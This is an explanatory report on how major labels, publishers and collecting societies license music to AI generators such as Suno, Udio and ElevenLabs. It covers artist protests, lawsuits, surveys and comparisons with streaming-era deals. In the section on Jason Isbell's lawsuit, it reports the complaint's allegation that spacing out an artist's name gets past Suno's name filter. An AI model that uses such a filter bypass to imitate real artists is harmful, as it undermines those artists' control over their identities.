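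Publishing the full contracts would let the three majors see one another's prices, which could make it easier for them to charge the same. That may be why the coalition added that disclosure must comply with antitrust law. But a songwriter deciding whether to opt in needs to know only what uses she is agreeing to, her share, how long the permission lasts and how she can withdraw it. Universal could give her those terms without revealing to Sony what Udio pays.

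### "Say No to Suno"

On 23 February 2026, seven people published an open letter urging artists to reject Suno. They were:

- Ron Gubitz, executive director of the Music Artists Coalition
- Helienne Lindvall, a songwriter and president of the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance
- David Lowery, who leads the bands Cracker and Camper Van Beethoven and edits The Trichordist, a blog about artists' rights
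- Tift Merritt, a singer on the board of the Artist Rights Alliance
- Blake Morgan, an artist who runs the independent company ECR Music Group
- Abby North, president of North Music Group
- Chris Castle of the Artist Rights Institute

The Trichordist's *Say No to Suno* compares Suno to the Louvre jewel thieves, who the signatories fear had the jewels recut for resale. The letter argues that earlier inventions, such as the CD, reproduced and distributed music, whereas Suno takes musicians' work and uses it to compete with them. It also accuses Suno of diluting royalties and supplying material to streaming fraudsters. Suno's Paul Sinclair had argued against walled gardens three weeks earlier, and the signatories reply that people put walls around gardens to keep out animals "seeking a free lunch".

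The letter cites a figure of seven million tracks generated on Suno each day. Deezer was then receiving about 60,000 AI tracks a day from all generators, less than 1% of that number. Most Suno songs therefore probably never reach a streaming service.

The letter also argues, less convincingly, that the economic value of a song lies "solely with Suno" because AI output is largely ineligible for copyright. But if nobody owns the copyright, Suno doesn't own it either, and a subscriber can still collect streaming royalties. Her main problem is that she may be unable to stop other people from copying the song.

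The letter doesn't mention Warner, which had licensed Suno three months earlier. The signatories agreed with Universal on walled gardens. Universal's Sir Lucian Grainge had told his staff in January that companies should not be "validating business models" that spread "AI slop", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Artist representatives launch ‘Say No To Suno’ campaign*. Gubitz had questioned Universal's own deal in October and criticised the labels again in June. His coalition seems to want Universal to win its argument with Suno and then apply the same standard to its own treatment of artists.

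### The letter of 22 June 2026

The European Music Managers Alliance (EMMA) coordinated the broadest letter to the labels and publishers. Music Week counted 29 signatories, but its list and Music Business Worldwide's both have 31 names. EMMA's *Artists And Songwriters Must Not Be Pressured Into AI Deals* now lists 37, including the British Musicians' Union.

About 22 of the original 31 organisations represent managers. The others include the Music Artists Coalition, the Black Music Action Coalition, the Featured Artists Coalition, which represents performers, and the Ivors Academy, which represents songwriters. Managers usually earn a percentage of an artist's income, so they have their own financial stake in the argument about pay.

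The letter sets out three principles:

- **Consent and control.** An artist must agree actively to each specific use. A label can't hide the permission in a broad clause, make it last forever or demand it as a condition of signing, and artists must be able to refuse without punishment.
- **Fair compensation.** The parties must make clear what percentage goes to the creator, the label and the AI company.
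- **Clarity and transparency.** Artists must learn which rights a deal includes, what it allows, how long it lasts and how to withdraw.

It then asks companies to commit publicly to "No default opt-ins", "No forced AI clauses", and no use of artists' work or identity without consent, pay and transparency. EMMA's shorter summary confusingly says "No more opt-ins", although the signatories want artists to opt in themselves rather than have labels do it for them.

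A ban on punishing artists who refuse to grant AI rights would be hard to enforce. A label could spend less on promoting a new singer who refused, and she could rarely prove why. A ban on making AI rights a condition of signing would be easier to check, because artists and their lawyers could compare contracts.

The signatories also say that artists hold many of the rights involved, including image and personality rights, moral rights (such as the right to object to distortions of their work) and performers' rights in their recordings. This claim is careful and works well for voice imitation. A companion statement quoted by Music Week makes the stronger claim that "in the majority of cases" the labels and publishers don't own the rights they are trading. That seems too strong for AI training, since a label often owns the recordings.

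### What the labels replied

In its reply to the letter, the IFPI, the record companies' trade body, cited its members' lawsuits, lobbying and licences, and invited everyone who wanted a healthy music business to work with it against irresponsible AI companies. Complete Music Update observed that the reply was about what AI companies owe artists and labels, on which the two groups mostly agree, while the letter was about what labels owe artists. The IFPI came closest to that subject when it said its members "have taken different approaches", but it did not describe them.

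Universal and Warner had issued statements earlier in June, after the musicians' union sued them. Universal said it was "striking responsible AI licensing agreements" so that artists and songwriters would get paid, campaigning for laws to protect them, and suing bad actors. Warner said it was "establishing guardrails" and building a healthy AI ecosystem "on behalf of artists everywhere". The statements give reasonable grounds for doing something about AI, but they don't address what share a musician gets or whether she can refuse.

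Universal added that the union had chosen to sue during contract talks, and that the company would keep trying to resolve the dispute in those talks. Managers and songwriters have no comparable negotiation with the majors. In Denmark, two performers' unions, Dansk Musiker Forbund and Dansk Artist Forbund, called in September for collective AI agreements with the record companies. Sanganee (2026), in *Musikerforbund mod Al-udbytning*, quotes the view that one individual can't intimidate a multinational label.

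In October, the American Federation of Musicians began a public campaign called "Human Made, Human Paid", ahead of talks due to resume on 3 November with the three majors and Disney's Hollywood Records. *AFM launches 'Human Made, Human Paid' AI Music Campaign* (Houghton, 2026) puts the union's membership at more than 80,000. The union's lawsuit is about payment and notice, while the campaign also asks for credit and for each musician's right to refuse the use of a performance in training. If five session players worked on a track, any one of them could then keep it out of a licence. The labels will probably find it easier to offer money than that veto.

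The Trichordist describes the campaign as a dispute over whether owning a recording lets a label license the human performance in it. The composer Will Wells, a union member, said musicians didn't want to stop the technology but did want a viable career.

United Musicians and Allied Workers (UMAW), a group that campaigns for better streaming pay, takes a stricter position. On 12 October, it called on streaming services to reject generative AI music and on everyone in the industry to label it. UMAW defines such music as the output of systems trained "without consent". It doesn't specify whether a label's consent is enough, so its position on songs from licensed models is unclear.

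### Jason Isbell's lawsuit

On 31 August 2026 the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell sued Suno in Boston, together with David Lowery, the blues musician Guy Forsyth and the saxophonist Eduardo Calle. They want to represent other musicians in a class action. Their complaint, which makes no copyright claim, alleges that Suno "distilled the identities of millions". According to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno*, the 17 counts concern the commercial use of musicians' names and identities, and the collection of "voiceprints", measurements that can identify a singer. Illinois law requires written consent to collect voiceprints.

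Given the prompt "jason isbell", Suno's v5 model produced "Paper Bell", an Americana song with fingerpicked guitar and, according to the complaint, Isbell's "clear male vocals and country twang". The prompt "Camper Van Beethoven" produced quirky alternative rock with touches of accordion and fiddle. The complaint lists about 20 more examples. It alleges that putting spaces between the letters of a name gets past Suno's filter, a trick the labels' testers had apparently used on Udio in 2024.

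Suno says it blocks artists' names in prompts and doesn't use them as a category of training data. Complete Music Update's *Latest Suno lawsuit accuses AI company of violating the publicity rights* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the company exists to help people make original music, "not to trade on anyone's name".

The examples are good evidence that some names got through the filter, but weaker evidence that the music model had learned what Isbell sounds like. Software that processes the prompt might have linked Isbell's name to Americana and requested that genre. The same kind of software could explain why Suno suggests "similar styles" when it removes a name, which the plaintiffs also cite. In a better test, listeners who hadn't seen the prompts would try to pick the "Isbell" songs out of a set of Suno's other Americana songs. Whether the songs sound like Isbell or just like Americana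 matters because the plaintiffs say they claim no right over any genre or style.

The case could affect the labels even though it doesn't name them as defendants. The plaintiffs argue that a label's power to license a recording doesn't include the performer's identity, and they cite Warner's promise that artists will control the use of their names and voices on Suno. If the court found that training itself had exploited musicians' identities, a label could no longer license training on its own authority. If the plaintiffs won only on the use of names in prompts, Suno could perhaps comply with a better filter, and labels could keep including artists by default. The complaint's examples come from models that Suno began to retire nine days later. Suno says the claims are without merit.

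### Musicians who use the programs

Ali Gatie, who lets fans rework his songs on Suno, is one of the few artists to have publicly explained why he works with the company. He told Axios that he tried Suno several years ago and wasn't impressed. Now he uses it to turn rough ideas into demos, which he finishes with his producers. He thinks that AI has faults, but that artists should help make it "a net positive for music" instead of just complaining.

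Gatie believes interactive listening will be "huge", and a great benefit to artists "if there is a way to monetize it", which suggests he wasn't yet earning much from the remixes. He uses Suno to make demos, which helps him write, and to let strangers remix songs he has already written. An artist could like one of these uses and dislike the other.

The majors have not published a list of artists who have opted in to voice imitation or remixing on Udio, Suno or KLAY. This doesn't mean artists are refusing, because Udio's new app has not launched and Suno has left its opt-in products for later. Brenda Lee's Spanish Christmas song, made through SoundLabs, is a rare named example of a major-label artist's AI voice.

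### What musicians told surveys

PRS for Music, which collects royalties for more than 180,000 British songwriters, composers and publishers, surveyed its members in September 2025. More than 2,630 replied (Moore, 2026, *Four in five creators worried about AI-generated music competing with human-created music*). Of these, 79% said they were worried about AI music competing with human-created music, five percentage points more than in 2023 (PRS for Music, *More creators now worried about AI music competing with human created music*). MusicRadar reports that 93% wanted to decide whether their music was used to train AI.

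In a second survey, Moises, which sells AI tools to musicians, and the research firm Water & Music questioned 1,525 musicians in November and December 2025. Their report, *Tools, Not Tricks* (2026), states that about 80% of respondents came from Moises' own users and followers. Two-thirds of all respondents had used AI for music in the past year.

| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
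|---|---|---|---|
| PRS for Music | PRS members | AI's potential to harm their livelihood | 76% agreed |
| PRS for Music | PRS members | Payment when music trains AI | 93% said artists deserve it |
| Moises and Water & Music | 983 who earn money from music | AI's effect on their music income in the past 12 months | 26% up, under 4% down, 56% no change |
| Moises and Water & Music | 1,021 who had used AI | Their biggest concerns about using it | 58% authenticity, 55% copyright and licensing, 37% job losses |

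The two sets of results are compatible because PRS asked about harm AI could do, while Moises asked about income over the past year. Musicians who chose an AI tool are also more likely to have found one that earns them money. Their gains may mean losses for others, since 20% of the AI users said AI had cut their spending on studio time or session musicians.

Among the AI users, 71% had separated the vocals or instruments in a recording, which is what Moises is best known for, and only 24% had used a tool like Suno to generate a full song from a text prompt. High use of AI is therefore poor evidence that musicians support the products the labels have licensed.

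Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey by the music software company Muse Group, only 41% rejected training on other people's work without permission. Muse seems to have asked musicians what they would accept in their software, while PRS asked about the use of their own music.

PRS and ISM, a musicians' association, each used their own results to lobby the British government; ISM's study found that 73% of respondents thought unregulated generative AI threatened their ability to earn a living (Complete Music Update's *UK government needs to urgently address creator concerns over AI* (2026)). None of the published results measures support for the labels' deals. Water & Music's *Artist AI Adoption & Sentiment Survey* asks artists, songwriters and producers, including those whose labels or publishers may have signed the new licences, what they think of them, but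 no results appear to be public yet.

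## How do the deals compare with earlier music licences?

Much of the suspicion about the AI deals comes from experience with streaming. When news of the talks broke in October 2025, Complete Music Update wrote that many creators expected the majors to negotiate in secret and put their own profits and share prices first, which was "pretty much what happened" with the first streaming deals. The labels did later share some of their gains from streaming, though on very different terms. The AI deals borrow a lot from the streaming contracts and less from older ways of licensing music.

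### Samples and downloads

A producer who wants to use a sample of an old record in a new track needs permission from the owners of both the recording and the song. Any of them can refuse, and they can listen to the new track before they decide. They negotiate the price case by case, commonly as a fee, a share of the new track's income, or both. A label that licenses its recordings for AI training can't listen first, because it has to agree before the songs made with the AI exist.

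Downloads were simpler, because the label let a shop sell copies and every sale triggered a payment for one identifiable record. On a 99-cent iTunes song, Apple kept about 30 cents, the label 47 and the artist 23, according to Lesser (2018). *Record Labels Shot the Artists, But They Did Not Share the Equity*, the source of these figures, is a student article in a Georgetown law journal that argues the artists' side. The figures include no separate amount for the songwriter, whom the label normally paid out of its share.

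American songwriters had little say in earlier licences. Under section 115 of the Copyright Act, once a song has come out on a record, other companies can distribute copies of it by paying a rate that a government board sets. Publishers blame this rule for their low share of streaming royalties, which Music Business Worldwide's *Kobalt's AI deal with Suno rival ElevenLabs guarantees publishing 'parity'* puts at about a quarter. In their view, section 115 doesn't cover AI training, so they can refuse to license songs for it or hold out for more money.

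### What Spotify agreed to pay

Labels had much more power over streaming than songwriters did. Lesser explains that a service where listeners choose individual songs needs each label's permission, because American law treats it as a substitute for buying albums. Spotify could hardly launch in the United States without the three majors, so each could bargain hard.

Spotify pays out about 70% of its revenue and divides the money according to plays. Suppose it takes in $1 million in a month, and one singer has 1% of the plays. Her recordings and the songs on them earn $7,000. By Lesser's figures, about $5,200 of that goes to her label, which pays her $1,040 if her royalty rate is 20%. The remaining $1,800 goes to the songwriters and publishers.

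The contracts were confidential, and outsiders first saw one in detail in 2015, when The Verge published Sony's 2011 agreement with Spotify. Spotify promised Sony advances of $9 million in the first year, $16 million in the second and $17.5 million if the deal ran for a third, according to Stereogum's *Leaked Spotify Contract Reveals Sony's Streaming Rates, Advances*. Spotify could recover each advance from the royalties that Sony's music earned that year.

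Engadget's *Spotify's deal with Sony reveals the high costs of streaming music* (2015) said musicians had probably received none of this money because, according to its sources, advances usually went straight to the record company. The Trichordist (2015) objected that an advance is a prepayment of royalties, so a label that receives one still owes its artists their royalties on the streams.

Both could be right. If Sony's music earned $7 million in the first year, Sony would owe artists their share of that $7 million. It would also keep the other $2 million of the advance, which no particular stream had earned. The industry calls this leftover breakage, and whether artists get any of it depends on the label's policy.

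An AI licence could produce far more breakage, because Suno can't tell which recordings earned the fee as reliably as Spotify can by counting plays. If a major receives a lump sum for training, the whole amount is like Sony's extra $2 million until the label decides how to divide it.

The leaked contract also had a "most favoured nation" clause, which guaranteed Sony that nobody else would get a better deal on advances (GW Law, 2015). If Universal had negotiated higher advances, Spotify would have had to raise Sony's too. Outsiders don't know whether the majors' AI licences contain similar clauses.

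### How the labels got their Spotify shares

The majors also received shares in Spotify. Music Business Worldwide's *Warner sells entire stake in Spotify, crediting artists with $126m* (2018) estimates that Warner received 4% of the company under licensing deals first signed in 2008. Later investment diluted these stakes. When Spotify went public in April 2018, Sony owned about 5.7%, Universal 3.5% and Warner 1.9%, according to Music Business Worldwide.

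Artists argued that the labels had obtained their Spotify shares because of the artists' recordings. They worried that a label might swap royalties, which it had to share, for equity it could keep. A lawsuit over music from *American Idol* alleged that Sony's dealings with Spotify had cost artists royalties. Fortune (2015) questioned why Sony would cheat its artists to benefit a company of which it owned only about 5%.

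That doubt is reasonable for a label that already has its shares. If the label accepts $1 less in royalties and its artist is on a 20% rate, the label loses 80 cents and the artist loses 20 cents. Spotify gains $1, but a 5% stake entitles the label to only five cents of that. Lesser suggests that the majors agreed to lower royalty rates in 2017 because they owned Spotify stock. On these figures that would have been a poor trade, and Universal had another reason to agree, since it won the right to withhold some new albums from Spotify's free users for a while.

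In the first licences, by contrast, a start-up that was short of cash could offer a label $1 of shares in place of $1 of royalties. A label that kept all the shares would gain the 20 cents it would otherwise have owed the artist. Lesser cites a label head who told *The New Yorker* that you might "take a discount in a business you have equity in".

### Who got the money when the labels sold

Warner and Sony promised in February 2016 to share the proceeds of any sale with artists. Lesser pointed out that artists had no legal right to the money and were relying on the labels' goodwill, and that courts had declined to step in because record contracts left such decisions to the label.

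| Seller | What it sold | Proceeds | Artists' share | Did the label deduct artists' debts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony | About half its stake, 2018 | $750–768 million | Each artist's royalty rate, applied to her part of the proceeds | No |
| Warner | Its whole stake, 2018 | $504 million | 25%, or $126 million | Yes |
| Universal | Almost a third of the shares it plans to sell, first half of 2026 | $467 million | Perhaps 28%, or $131 million | No |

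Sony calculated each artist's portion by averaging the artist's share of Sony's income from Spotify since 2008 with their share of its income from all formats. In an example from Music Business Worldwide, an artist with 0.33% of the Spotify income and 0.5% of the income from all formats would be allocated about $3.11 million of $750 million, and would receive $498,000 at a 16% royalty rate. The calculation covered nearly 100,000 artists.

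Sony therefore kept most of the money. But it paid artists at the rate they would have earned on royalties. Although the payment came up to ten years late, this largely removed the advantage of taking shares. Sony also ignored unrecouped balances, so artists who still owed it for old advances got cash.

Warner often kept its artists' share of the proceeds to recoup old advances, so a significant part of the $126 million it credited to them never left the company. It shared the proceeds with the independent labels it distributed only if their contracts required it, whereas Sony paid all eligible ones.

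Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, also sold all its Spotify shares for more than $125 million and immediately distributed the money to its members, according to a *Variety* report quoted in MacDailyNews' *Warner Music Group sells its entire stake in Spotify, realizing $504 million* (2018).

Universal kept its Spotify shares, and Taylor Swift is partly responsible for the terms its artists have on their sale. When she signed with the company in November 2018, she asked it to share the proceeds of any sale with its artists without deducting their debts, a condition she wrote "meant more to me than any other deal point". Universal agreed, and in April 2026 it announced that it would sell half its stake. It repeated that artists would share in the proceeds and said its own part would go first towards buying back Universal shares, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal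 is selling 50% of its Spotify stake, generating around $1.4 billion* (2026).

As of August 2026, Universal had not said what percentage artists would get or when it would pay them. The 28% in the table is an estimate that Music Business Worldwide's *Universal has sold a chunk of Spotify stock for around $467M* (2026) derived from figures in the investor Bill Ackman's failed bid for the company.

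Artists had no control over the timing of any of these sales. Warner's stake of roughly 2% would have been worth almost $2 billion at Spotify's August 2026 valuation, before further dilution, and a quarter of that would have been nearly $500 million. Nobody could have known this when Warner sold in 2018.

Overall, artists did better from the labels' Spotify shares than they might have feared, though it took years of pressure and, at Universal, the intervention of Taylor Swift. Warner reportedly has a stake in Suno. If it sells that stake, its artists can cite its 2018 sale of Spotify shares as a precedent for receiving part of the proceeds, but the same precedent would let Warner set their share against their debts to the label.

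### Is Suno the new YouTube?

Warner's Robert Kyncl instead compares AI music to user-generated content (UGC), such as the videos people upload, calling it "UGC on steroids". He was YouTube's chief business officer from 2010 to 2022. YouTube faced many copyright lawsuits in its early days, and in Music Business Worldwide's *Robert Kyncl justifies Suno deal, as UMG and Sony press on*, Kyncl recalls working to replace them with commercial relationships that made "billions of dollars – for everybody".

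YouTube's Content ID system made those relationships practical. A label gives YouTube a copy of a recording, and YouTube checks new uploads against the recording's fingerprint. If a wedding video contains the recording, the label can block the video, leave it up and track its views, or take advertising income from it. The label normally chooses its response in advance, so its staff don't have to review each video.

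The majors want AI companies to develop technology similar to YouTube's Content ID that detects when a model has used their music, according to a *Financial Times* report that Complete Music Update discusses. But Content ID looks for one recording inside another file, and a song generated by Suno's v6 usually doesn't contain any existing recording. Software could have a perfect fingerprint of every track in the training data and still find no match. It would have to estimate how much each track influenced the song, and a very large number of tracks might each have had a small influence.

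Mistakes would also be harder to correct. If Content ID wrongly claims the wedding video, the couple can play the record alongside it to show that the music is different. A drummer told that her playing contributed 0.002% to a generated song could not check that figure by listening.

YouTube and Suno also obtained the music differently. YouTube's users uploaded it, and American law can shield a website from damages for its users' infringement if the site meets certain conditions, such as removing material when the owner complains. Suno's engineers collected the recordings to train its models.

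Kyncl concedes part of this. He said that with user uploads the music "was attached to something else", while AI modifies it. That makes people more uncomfortable, he said, so the guardrails "have to be really strict". His comparison is useful as business history, since the labels made money from a company they had fought. It also suits remixing services such as Udio's Starstruck, where users pick a known song, but is much less helpful for deciding whom to pay when someone asks Suno for a sad country ballad.

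### Royalty societies

A café owner can't ask every songwriter for permission to play background music, so she buys a blanket licence from a royalty society such as Germany's GEMA. The licence covers a huge number of songs at a standard price. Songwriters consent when they join the society, and they generally can't refuse a particular café. In many countries a court or tribunal can review what the society charges.

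The United States has a related system for recordings on internet radio, where listeners don't choose the songs. The government board sets the price if the two sides don't agree on one, and the organisation SoundExchange divides the money. By law, 50% goes to the owner of the recording, 45% to the featured artist and 5% to a fund for session musicians and backing singers. The featured artist therefore gets $45 of every $100 directly. If an on-demand service pays the label $100, an artist on a 20% royalty earns $20, which the label may keep to reduce her debt.

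A similar law for AI would settle several arguments about pay, including the one about session musicians. But it would have a serious drawback for artists, because nobody can keep a recording off internet radio if the station follows the rules and pays. The managers and artists who wrote to the labels in June 2026 wanted the right to refuse as well as a fair share.

| Licence | What it permits | What triggers payment | Who agrees | Who sets the price |
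|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Use of part of a record in a new one | The agreement, and often the new track's income | Owners of the recording and the song | The parties, case by case |
| Download | Sale of copies | Each sale | The label; US songwriters usually can't refuse | The label and the shop for recordings; a US board for songs |
| Subscription streaming | Plays on demand | Plays, as a share of the total | The label; US songwriters have limited power to refuse | Private contracts for recordings; partly a US board for songs |
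| YouTube uploads | Music in users' videos | Income from videos that match | The owner, who can also block a video | YouTube and the owners, privately |
| Royalty society | A type of use, for a whole repertoire | Usually the use itself or the user's revenue | Members, when they join | The society, often subject to review |
| The majors' AI deals | Training and, in some deals, remixes and voices | Mostly unknown; Suno shares revenue | The label for training; the artist for her voice | The companies, privately |

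### Sweden's AI licence

In September 2025, STIM, the Swedish society for songwriters and publishers, announced what it called the world's first collective AI licence for music. The first customer was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up that lets people make covers and AI songs. GEMA had proposed a licence a year earlier, with a minimum royalty linked to the amount of music a model generates. GEMA's *Two components* explains that the licence would apply to any AI service operating in Germany, wherever the company trained its model.

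STIM's first AI licence was much narrower than Desmarais (2025) suggested in reporting that STIM had signed on behalf of its 100,000 members. STIM's *License for AI services* describes a licence covering both songs and recordings from a selected catalogue. STIM says it approached each songwriter and publisher individually and included only those who agreed. The recordings came from Cora Music, its music subscription business. STIM therefore offers a collective price but asks for individual consent, which collecting societies do not normally seek when they license music to a café.

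STIM has also published more about its terms than any of the majors:

- An AI company may train one version of a model and needs a new licence to retrain it.
- Users may send their songs to streaming services, but need separate permission for uses such as films, television and large advertising campaigns.
- The company must label the output as AI-generated and have a provider that STIM approves analyse which works influenced it.

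STIM divides the training money equally among the works in the licence. If an AI company paid $10,000 to train on 1,000 songs, each song would earn $10. STIM divides money from generated songs according to attribution, which it calls "relatively new and untested". Where the results aren't reliable, it will use information about the training data instead. At first, STIM requires monthly reports to evaluate the technology.

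*Generating Music, Paying Musicians* reports that the fee depends partly on how many works the AI company uses and how big its business is. It found no examples of actual payments soon after the launch. STIM's pages give no percentages, so a songwriter can see how STIM would divide the money but not how much there will be.

STIM allows exports to streaming services but says the output must not "erode the royalty pool" that pays for conventional music. This condition looks difficult to meet, because the streaming service would have to pay for AI tracks separately, or not at all, and STIM doesn't explain how a start-up like Songfox could arrange that.

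In its launch statement, STIM stressed that attribution would come from a "neutral, third-party" provider (CISAC, *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*). Nine months later, Warner agreed to buy Sureel, STIM's preferred provider (Music Business Worldwide, *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI, the attribution startup*), which made that description harder to defend.

### ElevenLabs, Kobalt and Merlin

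ElevenLabs reached agreements with the publisher Kobalt and with Merlin in August 2025, before any major label had settled with Suno or Udio. Its existing music generator had been trained on production music (tracks made for videos and advertisements). The company planned to train a "Pro" version on songs and recordings whose owners opted in.

Music Business Worldwide reported that a song qualified only if Kobalt controlled all its mechanical rights, meaning the rights to copy and distribute it, and Merlin had cleared the recording. A song was excluded if a Kobalt songwriter had written it with someone from another publisher, or if a major label owned the recording. These rules avoided disputes over who had consented, but they must have excluded many well-known songs.

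Kobalt's deal was worldwide and lasted two years, according to an email to its writers obtained by Billboard. Participants would share a pool according to how many of their works ElevenLabs used, with more money for songs that were popular on other platforms. Compared with STIM's equal payments, this system would pay more to a writer with one big hit and probably less to a writer with ten obscure songs.

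The email also promised that generated songs would include no existing lyrics, names or "identifiable soundalikes". It described the service as a source of background music for brands and studios, and said it was not meant to replace ordinary uses of the writers' songs. That may reassure writers of pop hits more than it reassures composers who make a living from production music.

Songs and recordings would each receive about half the royalties. To protect its half, Kobalt obtained a most-favoured-nation clause that covers record companies as well as publishers. If ElevenLabs were paying 10% of its revenue for songs and 10% for recordings, and a major label demanded 15%, agreeing would be more expensive because ElevenLabs would have to raise Kobalt's rate too. Sony's Spotify contract had the same kind of clause, but there it protected one of the most powerful companies in music from its rivals.

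Music Business Worldwide suggested that Kobalt's clause might deter large record companies. Universal did sign with ElevenLabs in September 2026, but it is unclear whether the clause applies to their separate platform.

The STIM and ElevenLabs deals show that AI companies will accept licences that exclude people's work unless they opt in. They don't prove that a major label could ask everyone for permission first, because both started with limited catalogues. Relying on willing participants is easier when nobody expects the whole Warner Records catalogue.

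### Which parts are new?

Payment for training is new. None of the five older licences charges for copies that nobody hears, and none had to set out how to pay the owner of a record that may have had only a tiny influence on the music produced.

Voice permissions are mostly new too. A sample contains a singer's voice only as part of a recording that somebody owns. An AI cover can use her voice without using any of her recordings, so she can license her voice herself. According to CMS's *AI developers pivot to licensing* (2025), voices and the reuse of compositions may come to have separate permissions and prices, possibly with ways for rights holders to withdraw.

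Limits on exporting songs have some precedent. Apple's early downloads carried copy protection, and Spotify's subscribers can't play its files outside the app. But those limits apply to recordings made by other people, whereas Suno and Udio restrict songs that their users helped to make.

The business terms are closer to those of earlier licences. As before, the majors have negotiated confidential contracts, Warner has reportedly taken shares in a start-up, and most artists will depend on their label to decide how to divide money that isn't tied to particular plays. Songwriters have the best chance of avoiding the streaming model, because Kobalt and the American publishers' association have obtained equal treatment for songs and recordings in at least part of their deals. That also has a precedent, since songs and recordings usually earn the same when used in films or advertisements.
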